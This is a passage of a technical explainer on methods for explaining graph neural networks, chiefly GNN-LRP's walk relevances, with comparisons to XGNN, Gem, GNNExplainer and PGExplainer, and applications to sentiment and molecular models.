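# GNN-LRP, XGNN and Gem: three ways of explaining graph neural networks

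## Graph neural networks and ways of explaining them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that link them. Chemists train GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Others use them to classify papers in a citation network, members of a social network, or sentences parsed into trees of words. Like other deep networks, a GNN returns a prediction without showing which atoms, links or words the prediction depended on. An explainer is a method, or a second trained network, that tries to supply this information.

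GNN-LRP, XGNN and Gem all explain a graph neural network that has already been trained, called the target GNN, without changing its weights. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, proposed GNN-LRP (LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation), which divides one prediction among the paths that information can take through the graph. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, trained a generator to build small graphs that the target GNN assigns to a chosen class with high probability. Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced Gem, which trains a second network to identify the part of an input graph responsible for a prediction.

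### From a graph to a prediction

A computer can store a graph with n nodes as two tables. The adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix X has one row for each node, with d numbers that describe it. In a molecule, these numbers usually identify the atom's element. Yuan and colleagues tested XGNN on a set of molecules that contains seven elements, so each atom's row has one 1 and six 0s. If a graph has no node features, every node starts with the same constant or with its degree (the number of edges it has).

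A GNN layer gives every node new features in two steps. In the aggregate step, each node collects the current features of its neighbours, and usually its own, and adds or averages them. In the combine step, a small neural network, the same one for every node, turns the collected sum into the node's new features. In the notation of Schnake and colleagues:

Zₜ = Λ Hₜ₋₁ (aggregate)

row K of Hₜ = Cₜ(row K of Zₜ), for every node K (combine)

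Here Hₜ holds the features of all nodes after layer t, and H₀ holds the graph's original node features. Λ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added on the diagonal, so that each node also receives its own features, and Cₜ is the small network of layer t. The details vary between types of GNN. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the type used for the target models of both XGNN and Gem, scales down the features passed along each edge according to the degrees of the two nodes, multiplies the sum by a trained weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function.

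A chain of three nodes, P–Q–R, shows what happens when layers are stacked. Suppose P has the feature 1, the other two have 0, and the combine step changes nothing. The values are 1, 1 and 0 after one layer, and 2, 2 and 1 after two. R's 1 came from P through Q, which took both layers. Q's 2 is the sum of two contributions from P, one that stayed at P for the first layer and moved to Q in the second, and one that moved to Q in the first layer and stayed there. Each of these routes is a walk, a sequence of nodes with one node for every stage from the input to the last layer.

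A network with L layers carries information across at most L edges. A prediction's computation graph is the part of the input that can influence it. For a prediction about one node, this is the neighbourhood within L steps of that node, while a prediction about a whole graph can depend on all of it.

After the last layer, a readout turns node features into the prediction. In node classification, the readout predicts a node's class from that node's final features. In graph classification, it first pools the features of all the nodes into one list of numbers. The molecule classifier that Yuan and colleagues explained has three GCN layers, averages the final features over all atoms, and passes the average through two ordinary layers. The classifier that Lin and colleagues explained takes the maximum over atoms instead of the average. GNNs can also predict missing links, but XGNN and Gem were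 tested only on classification.

### Why a graph is harder to explain than an image

In an image classifier the pixels enter at the first layer and nowhere else, so an explainer can trace the output back to them and stop. A graph enters at every layer, because Λ appears in every aggregate step. Written out for T layers and a readout g, the whole network is

f(Λ; H₀) = g(H_T(Λ, H_T₋₁(Λ, … H₁(Λ, H₀))))

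One could still treat H₀ as the input and give each node a score for its initial features. Schnake and colleagues object that such a score may reflect only the node's importance in the first layer. It also doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections, which users of graph models often want to know.

Using the same edges repeatedly also makes their contributions multiply. If edges PQ and QR in the chain have weights a and b, both equal to 1, R's value after two layers is a × b. Deleting either edge reduces this value to 0, so it can't be credited to one edge alone. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives a more practical case: an edge may matter only when another path closes a cycle with it, and then no sum of separate edge contributions captures their joint effect.

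The adjacency matrix is also discrete, since a bond is either there or not, whereas a pixel's brightness can change gradually. This rules out the most popular way of explaining an image classifier as a whole, which is to adjust random pixels by gradient steps until the score for a class is high. Yuan and colleagues name three obstacles to doing the same with graphs. First, gradient steps cannot adjust a table of 0s and 1s. Second, people can still recognise patterns in an abstract image, but an abstract graph with fractional edges means little to them. Third, the steps don't enforce rules such as the number of bonds an atom can form.

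Fractional edges also cause problems in explanations of single predictions. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem of "introduced evidence", where an edge of weight 0.4 may act on the network as a new signal that neither the presence nor the absence of the edge would have produced. The survey also points out that explanations of graphs can be hard to judge. Anyone can check whether a highlighted patch of a photograph contains the dog, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a highlighted ring of carbon atoms is a good reason for a prediction, and for some properties the chemistry is unsettled.

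### Scores for a single prediction

Most explainers take one prediction at a time and score how much each node, edge or feature of the input mattered to it. This score is called a saliency. Three ways of computing it are often used as baselines.

#### Gradient times input

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the input's value. For the function 3x − 2y at x = 2 and y = 1, the scores are 6 and −2, which add up to the output, 4. Every existing edge has weight 1, so for edges the score is just the edge gradient, which *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines as the derivative of the output with respect to the edge's weight.

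This goes wrong in the chain. R's value is a × b, and a and b are both 1, so its derivative with respect to each is 1. The two edge scores add up to 2, but the output is only 1, because the same product counts once for each edge. Differentiating with respect to both edges together gives a single share of 1, which belongs to the walk P–Q–R. GNN-LRP builds on this idea.

The plain gradient has weaknesses even in that improved form. Schnake and colleagues note that the shares no longer sum to the output if the network's neurons have bias terms (constants added to their inputs), and that the gradient becomes noisy in deep networks. The survey by Yuan and colleagues also mentions saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero even for inputs that matter a great deal.

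#### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues took another route and searched for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. Formally, they look for the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the model's output, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, so GNNExplainer replaces the search with a soft mask. It attaches one adjustable number to each edge, squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function σ, and multiplies the edge by the result. Gradient descent then minimises

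−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + a penalty on the size of the mask + a penalty on values far from 0 and 1

where ŷ is the class the target GNN originally predicted, M is the table of adjustable numbers and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. At the end the method drops the edges with low values and keeps the rest as the explanation. A similar mask can select node features. All this happens afresh for every prediction, so a thousand explanations take a thousand optimisations.

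Ying and colleagues argued that gradient methods suit graphs badly, since on a discrete adjacency matrix the gradient can be very large but only over very small intervals. In their tests GNNExplainer beat the gradient and attention baselines by 17.1% on average. The gap between the two approaches now looks narrower than it did in 2019. He and colleagues showed that when an edge's gradient keeps the same sign for every mask weight between 0 and 1, GNNExplainer's mask follows that sign. The best weight is 1 if raising it always increases the predicted class's score, and 0 if raising it always lowers the score. The condition is strict, but in their experiments it held "surprisingly often". This also explains a known fault of GNNExplainer, which does not distinguish edges that count against the prediction from irrelevant ones. They add that simple saliency maps have remained a strong baseline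 across published comparisons and often outperform more elaborate methods, which is hard to reconcile with the view that gradients are unsuited to graphs.

#### PGExplainer

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced the separate optimisations with one trained predictor of masks. For each edge, PGExplainer takes the final-layer features of its two end nodes, zᵢ and zⱼ, and feeds them to a small neural network:

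ωᵢⱼ = MLP(zᵢ, zⱼ)

ωᵢⱼ is the log-odds that the edge belongs in the explanation. To explain the class of a single node, the small network also takes that node's features as input, because an edge may matter for one node and not for another. During training, the method samples random subgraphs according to these odds, runs the target GNN on them, and adjusts the small network so that the outputs stay close to the original predictions. The sampled edge weights are not exactly 0 or 1, so the method can use gradient descent, but they are close enough to reduce the problem of introduced evidence.

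The same small network handles every edge of every training graph. Once trained, it explains a new input in a single pass, which Luo and colleagues measured as up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. However, it needs the target GNN's internal node features, which are unavailable to someone who can only send inputs to the model and receive predictions. Lin and colleagues made this limitation one of their main arguments for Gem.

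### What separates the methods

Surveys of the field classify explainers in many ways. Three distinctions matter most for GNN-LRP, XGNN and Gem: whether the method explains one prediction or the whole model, whether it uses the target GNN's weights or only queries the GNN, and whether it outputs a score, a walk, a subgraph or a new graph.

Explanations of graph neural networks can be instance-level, explaining one prediction on one input, or model-level, explaining what makes the model predict a class in general, without reference to a particular input. Some writers call these "local" and "global" explanations. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) still organises its account around this division. XGNN states the model-level task as an optimisation problem, which is to find the graph G, among all possible graphs, that maximises P(f(G) = c), the probability the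 model gives to class c.

According to Yuan and colleagues, trusting a model on the basis of instance-level explanations requires inspecting many of them, while a model-level explanation takes less checking but is less precise. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) still counts only a few model-level methods and credits XGNN with starting this line of work.

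PGExplainer gives instance-level explanations, because each mask it returns covers one input, even though its mask predictor is trained on many. Descriptions of the method sometimes mix up the instance and model levels. Luo and colleagues claim a "global view" for it, and *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) refers to model-level explanations "for each instance".

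*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) separates white-box methods, which need the model's parameters, internal features or gradients, from black-box methods, which need only its inputs and outputs. GNN-LRP is white-box because it requires the weights of all layers. XGNN needs only predicted probabilities. Gem, by Lin and colleagues, also queries the target GNN and does not require it to be differentiable, but its training compares the GNN's outputs with the true labels, so it needs labelled examples as well. GNNExplainer is a borderline case. The survey by Yuan and colleagues lists it in its text among methods that need only inputs and outputs, but GNNExplainer learns its mask from gradients that pass through the target GNN, which an ordinary prediction service does not supply.

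The kind of output an explanation method produces limits what can be compared. Walk scores give the most detail about a single prediction, because they can be added up over all walks that use the same edges, while the walks cannot be recovered from edge scores. A subgraph shows which part of the input to keep, but not the order in which information moved through it. A new graph need not resemble any input, and Luo and colleagues noted that XGNN's explanation may not be a substructure of any real graph.

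| Method | What it explains | Access to the target GNN | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | one prediction | reads the weights of all layers | a score for each walk |
| XGNN | a class, for the model as a whole | queries predicted probabilities | a new graph |
| Gem | one prediction | queries outputs | a subgraph of the input |

Gem's row departs from a common grouping because Gem is much closer to PGExplainer than to XGNN in what it explains and what it returns. Kakkad and colleagues group Gem with XGNN as "generation-based" methods, and both do train a network that produces graphs. But Gem's generator takes the computation graph of one instance and returns a weight for each edge. The edges with the highest weights form the explanation, which can therefore leave out parts of the input but cannot add new ones. XGNN starts with a single node and adds edges until it has a graph that may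 not occur anywhere in the data.

The name XGNN causes some confusion because Li and colleagues use "XGNNs" as shorthand for explainable graph neural networks in general, and one of their tables lists GNN-LRP under XGNN methods. The XGNN of Yuan and colleagues is one method in that large family.

### The datasets that recur

Most tests use synthetic graphs and molecules. Researchers add motifs, which are small patterns of connected nodes, to the synthetic graphs and let them determine the labels, so they know in advance what a good explanation should find. Molecules are more realistic, but researchers can't be as certain what a good explanation of them should find. Ying and colleagues built the first two datasets below, and Luo and colleagues built the third.

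- BA-Shapes is one random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached and some stray edges added; each node's class is its position in a house (top, middle or bottom) or outside one.
- Tree-Cycles is a balanced binary tree with six-node rings attached, 80 by the description though the published total of 871 nodes fits 60; a node's class is whether it belongs to a ring.
- BA-2motif is a set of small random graphs, 800 or 1,000 of them (Luo and colleagues give both figures), half with a house attached and half with a five-node ring; the graph's class is which of the two it has.
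- MUTAG consists of 188 nitro compounds with about 18 atoms each, as *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) describes it, labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*; *Literature Review* (2022), on graph methods in chemistry, gives the split as 125 with high activity and 63 with little or none.
- Mutagenicity is a set of 4,337 molecules with about 30 atoms each, according to *MAGE* (2024), labelled for the same effect on the same bacterium.

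Papers often call the larger molecule set, Mutagenicity, by the name of the smaller one, MUTAG. Ying et al. and Luo et al. call the 4,337 molecules "MUTAG", Lin et al. call them "Mutag", and *MAGE* uses "Mutag" in its table and "Mutagenicity" in its text. Yuan et al. tested XGNN on the real MUTAG, which has 188 compounds. The published XGNN and Gem explanations of what makes a molecule mutagenic are therefore of different models trained on different sets of molecules.

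## How GNN-LRP assigns relevance to walks

GNN-LRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015 to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Ordinary LRP gives each input one score. GNN-LRP uses nearly the same arithmetic but tracks the nodes that each share of the output passed through, so it scores walks instead.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

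LRP starts with the number to explain, such as the score for a class, and assigns all of it to the output neuron as that neuron's relevance. It then works backwards. In each layer it divides every neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the inputs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (qⱼₖ / Σᵢ qᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Here j is a neuron in the lower layer, k is a neuron in the layer above, and qⱼₖ measures how much j contributed to k. The sum over i covers all the neurons that feed k, so the fractions for each k add up to 1 and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This is called conservation. *Peering inside the black box* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to mass flowing through a pipe or current through a junction.

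The simplest choice for qⱼₖ is the activation of j times the weight of its link to k. The shares can then become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The gamma rule reduces this problem by strengthening the positive weights:

qⱼₖ = aⱼ · (wⱼₖ + γ max(0, wⱼₖ))

The activation aⱼ must not be negative. The common ReLU function ensures this by replacing negative values with 0. The user chooses a γ of 0 or larger.

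Suppose a neuron receives +3 from one input and −2 from another, and 1 unit of relevance arrives from the layer above. With γ = 0, the shares are 3 and −2. With γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles to 6, the total becomes 4, and the shares are 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, and as γ grows the shares approach 1 and 0. Increasing γ shrinks the shares more when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are +3 and −2.9, the shares are 30 and −29 with γ = 0, but about 1.9 and −0.9 with γ = 1.

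### What a node score leaves out

The most direct way to use LRP on a graph neural network is to run it back to the first layer and, for each node, add up the relevance of its initial features. Pope and colleagues (2019) proposed a framework of this kind that lets the user score nodes with LRP, gradient times input or another technique. Other researchers had already applied LRP to graph convolutional networks for text, scoring single nodes and edges.

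Schnake and colleagues objected that such scores can miss what a node does in later layers, as a small network shows. Three nodes form a path, 1–2–3, and each is also connected to itself. All connections and trained weights equal 1, and each node has a single feature. The network has two layers, and its readout sums the final values.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial value | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
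| After layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| After layer 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |

The output is 19. Applying LRP down to the first layer gives node 1 a relevance of 5, node 2 14 and node 3 0. (All weights are positive, so γ cancels out.) Deleting node 3 lowers the output to 12, even though its relevance is 0. Its initial value of 0 contributes nothing, but the node also receives values from node 2, passes some of them back, and adds its own final value to the readout.

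A walk here has three nodes, one for the input and one for each layer, and its relevance equals the initial value of its first node.

| First node | Walks that avoid node 3 | Walks that visit node 3 | Relevance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1–1, 1–1–2, 1–2–1, 1–2–2 | 1–2–3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–1–1, 2–1–2, 2–2–1, 2–2–2 | 2–2–3, 2–3–2, 2–3–3 | 2 |
| 3 | none | 3–2–1, 3–2–2, 3–2–3, 3–3–2, 3–3–3 | 0 |

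The walks that visit node 3 have a total relevance of 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, which equals the drop in the output when node 3 is removed. The other eight walks have a total relevance of 12. This is the subgraph relevance of nodes 1 and 2, meaning the total relevance of all walks that stay among them.

Adding up the walk scores by first node gives 5, 14 and 0 again. Schnake and colleagues point out that this kind of pooling always reproduces the node scores of Pope and colleagues' method. Adding up the walk scores by last node gives 6, 8 and 5, the final values in the first table. So we can use the walk scores to divide the same output among the nodes by where the information started or by where it ended, with quite different results.

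The exact match with deletion depends on the network being linear. He et al. proved a related result for linear GNNs: removing any set of edges from a single layer changes the output by exactly the sum of those edges' gradient scores in that layer. With ReLU, the two can differ. If the neuron with contributions +3 and −2 loses its positive input, its sum becomes −2 and its activation falls from 1 to 0, but that input's share was 3 with γ = 0 and 1.5 with γ = 1. In a GCN, deleting a node also changes the degrees of its neighbours, which changes the weights of the remaining edges. A walk's relevance is a share of the output the network produced for the original graph, and it doesn't reliably predict the output for a different one.

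### Expanding the output over edges

Schnake and colleagues derive walk scores from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point using its derivatives. First-order terms involve one variable each, second-order terms involve pairs, and so on. A first-order expansion in the initial features H₀ gives node scores. To capture joint effects of edges, they instead expand the output in the entries of Λ, the connection matrix, and take the terms of order T, the number of layers.

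Each of these terms belongs to a collection of T edges in which edges can repeat and order doesn't count. Schnake and colleagues call this a bag of edges. Its relevance is

R_B = (1 / α_B!) · (∂ᵀf / ∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ · … · λ_T

where λ₁ to λ_T are the weights of the edges in the bag B. The factor α_B! corrects for repeats: for an edge that occurs m times, it contributes m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1. For example, if the output is simply λ², the second derivative is 2, multiplying by λ · λ gives 2λ², and dividing by 2! recovers λ².

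A Taylor expansion normally needs a well-chosen reference point and has leftover terms. Proposition 1 of the GNN-LRP paper gives conditions that avoid both problems. The combine steps and the readout must be piecewise linear (made of linear pieces, as ReLU is) and positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number s multiplies the output by s. ReLU layers without bias terms meet both conditions, and so does a readout that adds or averages.

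Λ enters once per layer, so multiplying all connections by s multiplies the output by sᵀ. In the three-node network, halving every connection reduces the output from 19 to 19/4 = 4.75. Scaling by a positive number never changes the sign of a value that enters a ReLU, so the network stays on the same linear piece of every function as Λ is scaled down towards zero. On that piece, the output is a polynomial in which every term is a product of exactly T connections. Schnake and colleagues take sΛ as the reference point and let s shrink to 0. In this limit, the expansion's terms of order below T vanish. Those of order above T are already zero, so the relevances of the bags add up exactly to the output.

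A bag does not record the order in which the network used its edges. In a three-layer network, the walks 2–2–3–2 and 2–3–2–2 use the same connections and fall into the same bag, although the first stays at node 2 in the first layer and the second does so in the last. Scoring each walk separately preserves this difference. One can add up the scores of the walks in a bag, but can't recover them from the bag's relevance. Walk scores are also easier to compute, because they don't require derivatives of order T.

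### GNN-GI, the gradient version

To get from bags to walks, Schnake and colleagues give each layer its own copy of Λ. A connection in layer 1 and the same connection in layer 2 then count as separate variables. Each copy enters the computation only once, which turns the high-order derivative into a chain of ordinary first derivatives. For a walk that ends with the nodes K, L and M, the first two steps are

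R_LM = (∂f / ∂λ_LM) · λ_LM

R_KLM = (∂R_LM / ∂λ_KL) · λ_KL

with λ_LM taken from the last layer's copy and λ_KL from the copy one layer below. The procedure continues down to the input. Each step is a gradient times an input, so they named the method GNN-GI.

In the three-node network, the walk 2–3–3 ends with node 3's connection to itself. This connection carries node 3's value after layer 1, which is 2, into the output, so R₃₃ = 2. In layer 1, node 3 got this value entirely from node 2, whose initial value was 2. The walk 2–3–3 therefore has relevance 2, and 3–3–3 has relevance 0.

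GNN-GI gives the exact expansion under the conditions of Proposition 1. But like the plain gradient, it handles biases and deep networks poorly, so Schnake and colleagues treat it as a baseline.

### The GNN-LRP rule

GNN-LRP replaces each gradient step with an LRP step. For a GCN with ReLU, the rule that extends a walk by one node is

R_jKL… = Σ_(k in K) [ λ_JK hⱼ w′ⱼₖ / Σ_J Σ_(j in J) λ_JK hⱼ w′ⱼₖ ] · R_kL…

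- Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for neurons, the separate numbers that make up a node's features. J, K and L are nodes in consecutive layers, with J nearest the input.
- R_kL… is the relevance that has already reached neuron k of node K from the upper part of the walk.
- hⱼ is the activation of neuron j in node J, and λ_JK is the weight of the connection from J to K.
- w′ⱼₖ = wⱼₖ + γ max(0, wⱼₖ) is the trained weight after the gamma rule has strengthened its positive part.
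- The denominator adds up the same product over all neurons of all nodes that feed k, including K itself through its self-connection.

GNN-LRP differs from ordinary LRP only in the outer sum. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance that neuron j receives from all the nodes it feeds, which loses the route. GNN-LRP adds up only the relevance from the neurons of node K, and keeps K in the label. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (Esders, Schnake and colleagues, 2025) describes this as removing a sum and retaining its index. After T steps the label lists T + 1 nodes, and a final sum over the neurons of the first node gives the relevance of the whole walk.

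Because of these sums, the most relevant route between neurons may not be part of the most relevant walk between nodes. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many weak routes can add up to one strong walk.

Other architectures need different rules. In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a small multi-layer network processes each node's collected features. GNN-LRP first applies ordinary LRP through this small network, down to the collected features, and then divides each feature's relevance among the neighbours that supplied it, in proportion to λ_JK hⱼ. In a spectral network, several connection matrices act side by side, each with its own trained weights. The rule sums their contributions, and γ strengthens the positive products of connection and weight instead of the positive weights alone. Some of these matrices can link nodes two edges apart, so one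 step of a walk can skip a node.

With γ = 0, the GCN rule gives the same scores as GNN-GI. With a larger γ, the rule no longer corresponds to a single expansion of the whole network. Schnake and colleagues justify it with deep Taylor decomposition, which treats LRP as many small expansions, one per neuron. This requires that a neuron's relevance equal its activation times a factor that stays nearly constant when the activations below it change slightly. For the GCN, they show that if one layer has this form, the next layer down has it too, assuming the new factor depends only weakly on the activations. They also tried a variant that applies γ to whole nodes instead of neurons, but it loses the required form after one step. GNN-LRP's scores are steadier than GNN-GI's, but they rely on an approximation that GNN-GI doesn't need.

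The method is fairly simple to implement. The programmer rewrites each layer to compute pₖ, the sum with the adjusted weights, and multiply it by hₖ / pₖ, which the software treats as a constant. The activations stay the same, but automatic differentiation now returns the LRP factors instead of the true gradient. A mask in each layer restricts the backward pass to the node that the walk visits there. Removing a layer's mask adds up the relevance of the walks through all nodes at that layer. Each walk requires one backward pass, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers.

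### Negation and actors' names in a sentiment model

Schnake and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN to classify film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. The graph for each sentence was its parse tree, with words as nodes. They explained the difference between the positive and negative class scores, using γ = 3. A walk in this model covers at most three different words.

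In one sentence that mixed praise and criticism, the walks through "the best movies" counted towards a positive sentiment and those through "boring pictures" towards a negative one. For comparison, the GNN-LRP paper also explained a bag-of-words model, which scores words without their context and amounts to a GNN with no layers. That model counted "like" as positive despite the "didn't" before it, while the GNN handled the two words together. This example illustrates that the GNN took account of negation, but it can't show how often the GNN did so.

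Walks also helped explain errors. The GNN classified a sarcastic sentence as positive because short positive combinations such as "more entertained" dominated, and no relevant walk connected the words that together made the sentence sarcastic. In another sentence that the model classified as positive, "Hugh Grant" counted as evidence for a positive review and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence for a negative one. Swapping the names and running the model again would test this bias directly.

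"Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks" then averages walk scores over the whole dataset. Most of the strongest walks made sense, such as "solidly" for positive and "dead weight" for negative. But "lewis" ranked among the most positive single words, and "charlie sorry" among the most negative pairs. Averaging can reveal a bias towards a name without anyone reading individual explanations, so it is more useful for auditing a model than explaining a few chosen sentences.

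GNN-LRP can also explain an image classifier, VGG-16, by treating its grid of image positions as a graph. VGG-16 had a known flaw of recognising dumbbells partly by the arm holding them. In one picture, the walks in the middle layers gathered separately at the arm and the dumbbell, and those in the last block converged near the wrist. A map of relevant pixels could have highlighted both objects but would not have shown where the network combined them.

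### Bond order in a chemistry model

SchNet is a GNN that predicts properties of molecules from the types of their atoms and the distances between the atoms. Schnake and colleagues trained a three-layer version on 110,000 small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset. They tested it on 13,885 other molecules, where it predicted the atomisation energy, which is the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into single atoms, with an average error of 0.015 electronvolts. They defined the sign of the energy so that a high value means a molecule is hard to break.

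For paracetamol, most of the relevance belonged to walks that stayed at one atom or crossed one edge, usually a chemical bond. Double bonds and bonds in the aromatic ring contributed positively, and regions of single bonds contributed negatively. Over 1,000 randomly chosen molecules, the average contribution rose from single to double to triple bonds, as chemists would expect, since bonds of higher order take more energy to break. SchNet receives the distances between atoms as input, but not the bond types. Bonds of higher order tend to be shorter, and the walk scores suggest that the model learned to use this information.

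They also explained predictions of the dipole moment, which measures the separation of positive and negative charge in a molecule. The output is the length of a vector, and computing it involves a nonlinear step that the method can't handle directly. They therefore fixed the predicted direction and explained the vector's component in that direction. The contributions changed gradually from one end of the molecule to the other, in line with the two poles. Three-edge walks appeared to weaken the contributions of one-edge walks, a correction that node scores would have hidden.

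These chemistry results don't test the gamma rule, because SchNet lacks the layer structure that the rule needs. GNN-LRP therefore had to use γ = 0, which makes its scores the same as GNN-GI's. The results support walks as a form of explanation, but they can't show that LRP finds better walks than gradients do.

### Checking machine-learned molecular potentials

Recent applications focus on machine-learned potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers use these models to simulate how molecules move. A potential can predict energies and forces accurately on test data and still produce a simulation in which the molecule flies apart, so users need other ways to check it.

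Esders and colleagues used GNN-LRP to build such checks for SchNet and PaiNN, a GNN that also represents directions in space. They converted the walk relevances into importances that add up to 1, and measured a walk's size as the diameter of the smallest sphere that contains its atoms. A model's interaction range is the size of the largest walk with an importance above 0.001. The strength of the interaction between two atoms is the total importance of all walks that visit both.

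Some results matched chemical expectations. One can estimate a molecule's energy by adding up local contributions, whereas the energy of its highest occupied electron orbital depends on the whole molecule. The interaction range was accordingly shorter in models trained on molecular energy (4.1 ångströms for SchNet and 3.9 for PaiNN) than in models trained on the orbital energy (7.0 for both). Other results depended on the architecture. Bonded pairs of nitrogen atoms had the strongest interactions in SchNet's energy model and the weakest in PaiNN's. Esders and colleagues could not say which was closer to the truth, because no accepted reference for interaction strengths exists.

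They then trained five PaiNN models, with one to five layers, on a 42-atom peptide. The cutoff is the distance within which atoms exchange information directly. They shortened it as they added layers, so that the number of layers times the cutoff was always 15 ångströms. They ran 30 simulations with each model and counted a simulation as failed if the energy left a plausible range, which usually meant an atom had broken away.

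| Layers | Cutoff (ångströms) | Force error on test data (kcal/mol/Å) | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 11 of 30 |

The one-layer and two-layer models had the same force error, but only the one-layer model was unstable. Its interaction strength stopped falling beyond about 5 ångströms, although interactions between atoms should keep weakening with distance. In the five-layer model, the strengths of equally distant pairs differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Esders and colleagues suspect this explains the model's failures, but it also had the largest test error, so the walk scores are less clearly needed in that case.

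A second comparison, between two three-layer models that differed only in whether a smooth function faded out interactions towards the cutoff, is more convincing. The force errors were 0.163 with the function and 0.159 without it, yet 1 of 30 simulations failed with the function and 24 of 30 without it. In the model without the function, the walk scores showed interaction strength falling with distance and then rising again, a fault that was not apparent from the test error. All these models describe one peptide, and the researchers chose some of the settings because they expected trouble, so it is unclear how well the check would predict failures among models that people would actually use.

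In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (2025, the published version of a 2024 preprint), Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues studied coarse-grained potentials, which replace groups of atoms with single beads to make simulations faster. They added up the relevance of walks to get the contributions of pairs and triplets of beads. Triplets contributed almost nothing in methane but a great deal in water, where the strongest stabilising contributions were at angles of about 50 to 60 degrees. Two different GNN architectures gave similar patterns.

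An independent test supports this reading. A simpler model fitted with only pair interactions reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong, as one would expect if only water needs triplet interactions.

The analysis also exposed a small fault in one methane model. A few triplets had a stabilising effect even though two of their beads were only 3.15 ångströms apart, a distance at which beads should repel each other. Such configurations were very rare in the training data. The repulsion between pairs was ten times stronger than this effect, so the simulations looked normal and ordinary checks had not revealed the fault.

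For the small protein NTL9, the pair interactions that stabilised the folded state matched its known sheets and helix. Bonneau and colleagues also replaced single amino acids in the model's input. Changing the leucine at position 30 to the larger phenylalanine destabilised the whole helix, which fits laboratory evidence that even small changes in size at this position weaken the protein. They chose well-studied systems to validate the method, and say the next step is to use it on systems whose physics is still unknown.

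### Where the method runs into trouble

Conservation is exact only for some networks. Biases break it in GNN-GI, and Schnake and colleagues say that LRP conserves the output better, though not necessarily exactly, when biases are negative. *scSpecies*, a paper on comparing single-cell data across species, treats the bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1. This makes the total add up, but the share assigned to the extra input belongs to no node or walk. Smooth activation functions cause a similar problem. Esders and colleagues present conservation as a general property of GNN-LRP, while Bonneau and colleagues point out that with SiLU, the smooth function in their potentials, the relevances no longer add up to the energy, so they report relevances without energy units. The importances of Esders and colleagues avoid the problem because they add up to 1 whatever the original total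 was.

The choice of γ also changes the explanation, and no ground truth determines which value is right. In the single-neuron example, the input that contributed −2 has a share of −2 with γ = 0 but only −0.5 with γ = 1. Schnake and colleagues used γ = 3 for the sentiment model, 2 and 1 in the two layers of a GIN, and 0.5 in the middle block of VGG-16, halving it in each later block. A user who wants to know how strongly something counted against a prediction should compare several values of γ.

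Every architecture also needs its own propagation rule. *Relevant Walk Search* covers any GNN for which such a rule exists, but someone has to derive the rule and check that it suits the model's layers. Bonneau and colleagues had to use a generalised gamma rule because of the SiLU activation function. Because the rules use the model's weights, GNN-LRP can't explain a model that users can only query.

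Long lists of walks are hard to read. The three-node network already has 17 walks. Paracetamol has 20 atoms, and if all of them could exchange information directly, a three-layer model would have 20⁴ = 160,000 walks. Schnake and colleagues had to draw walks of different lengths in separate pictures to make the dipole explanation legible. Bonneau and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that a single walk is too abstract to correspond to a physical quantity, so they worked with pairs and triplets. In practice, users mostly read the summed relevance of walks for a bond, a phrase or a group of atoms. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* that one can compute such sums without scoring each walk separately.

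## Finding relevant walks without listing them all

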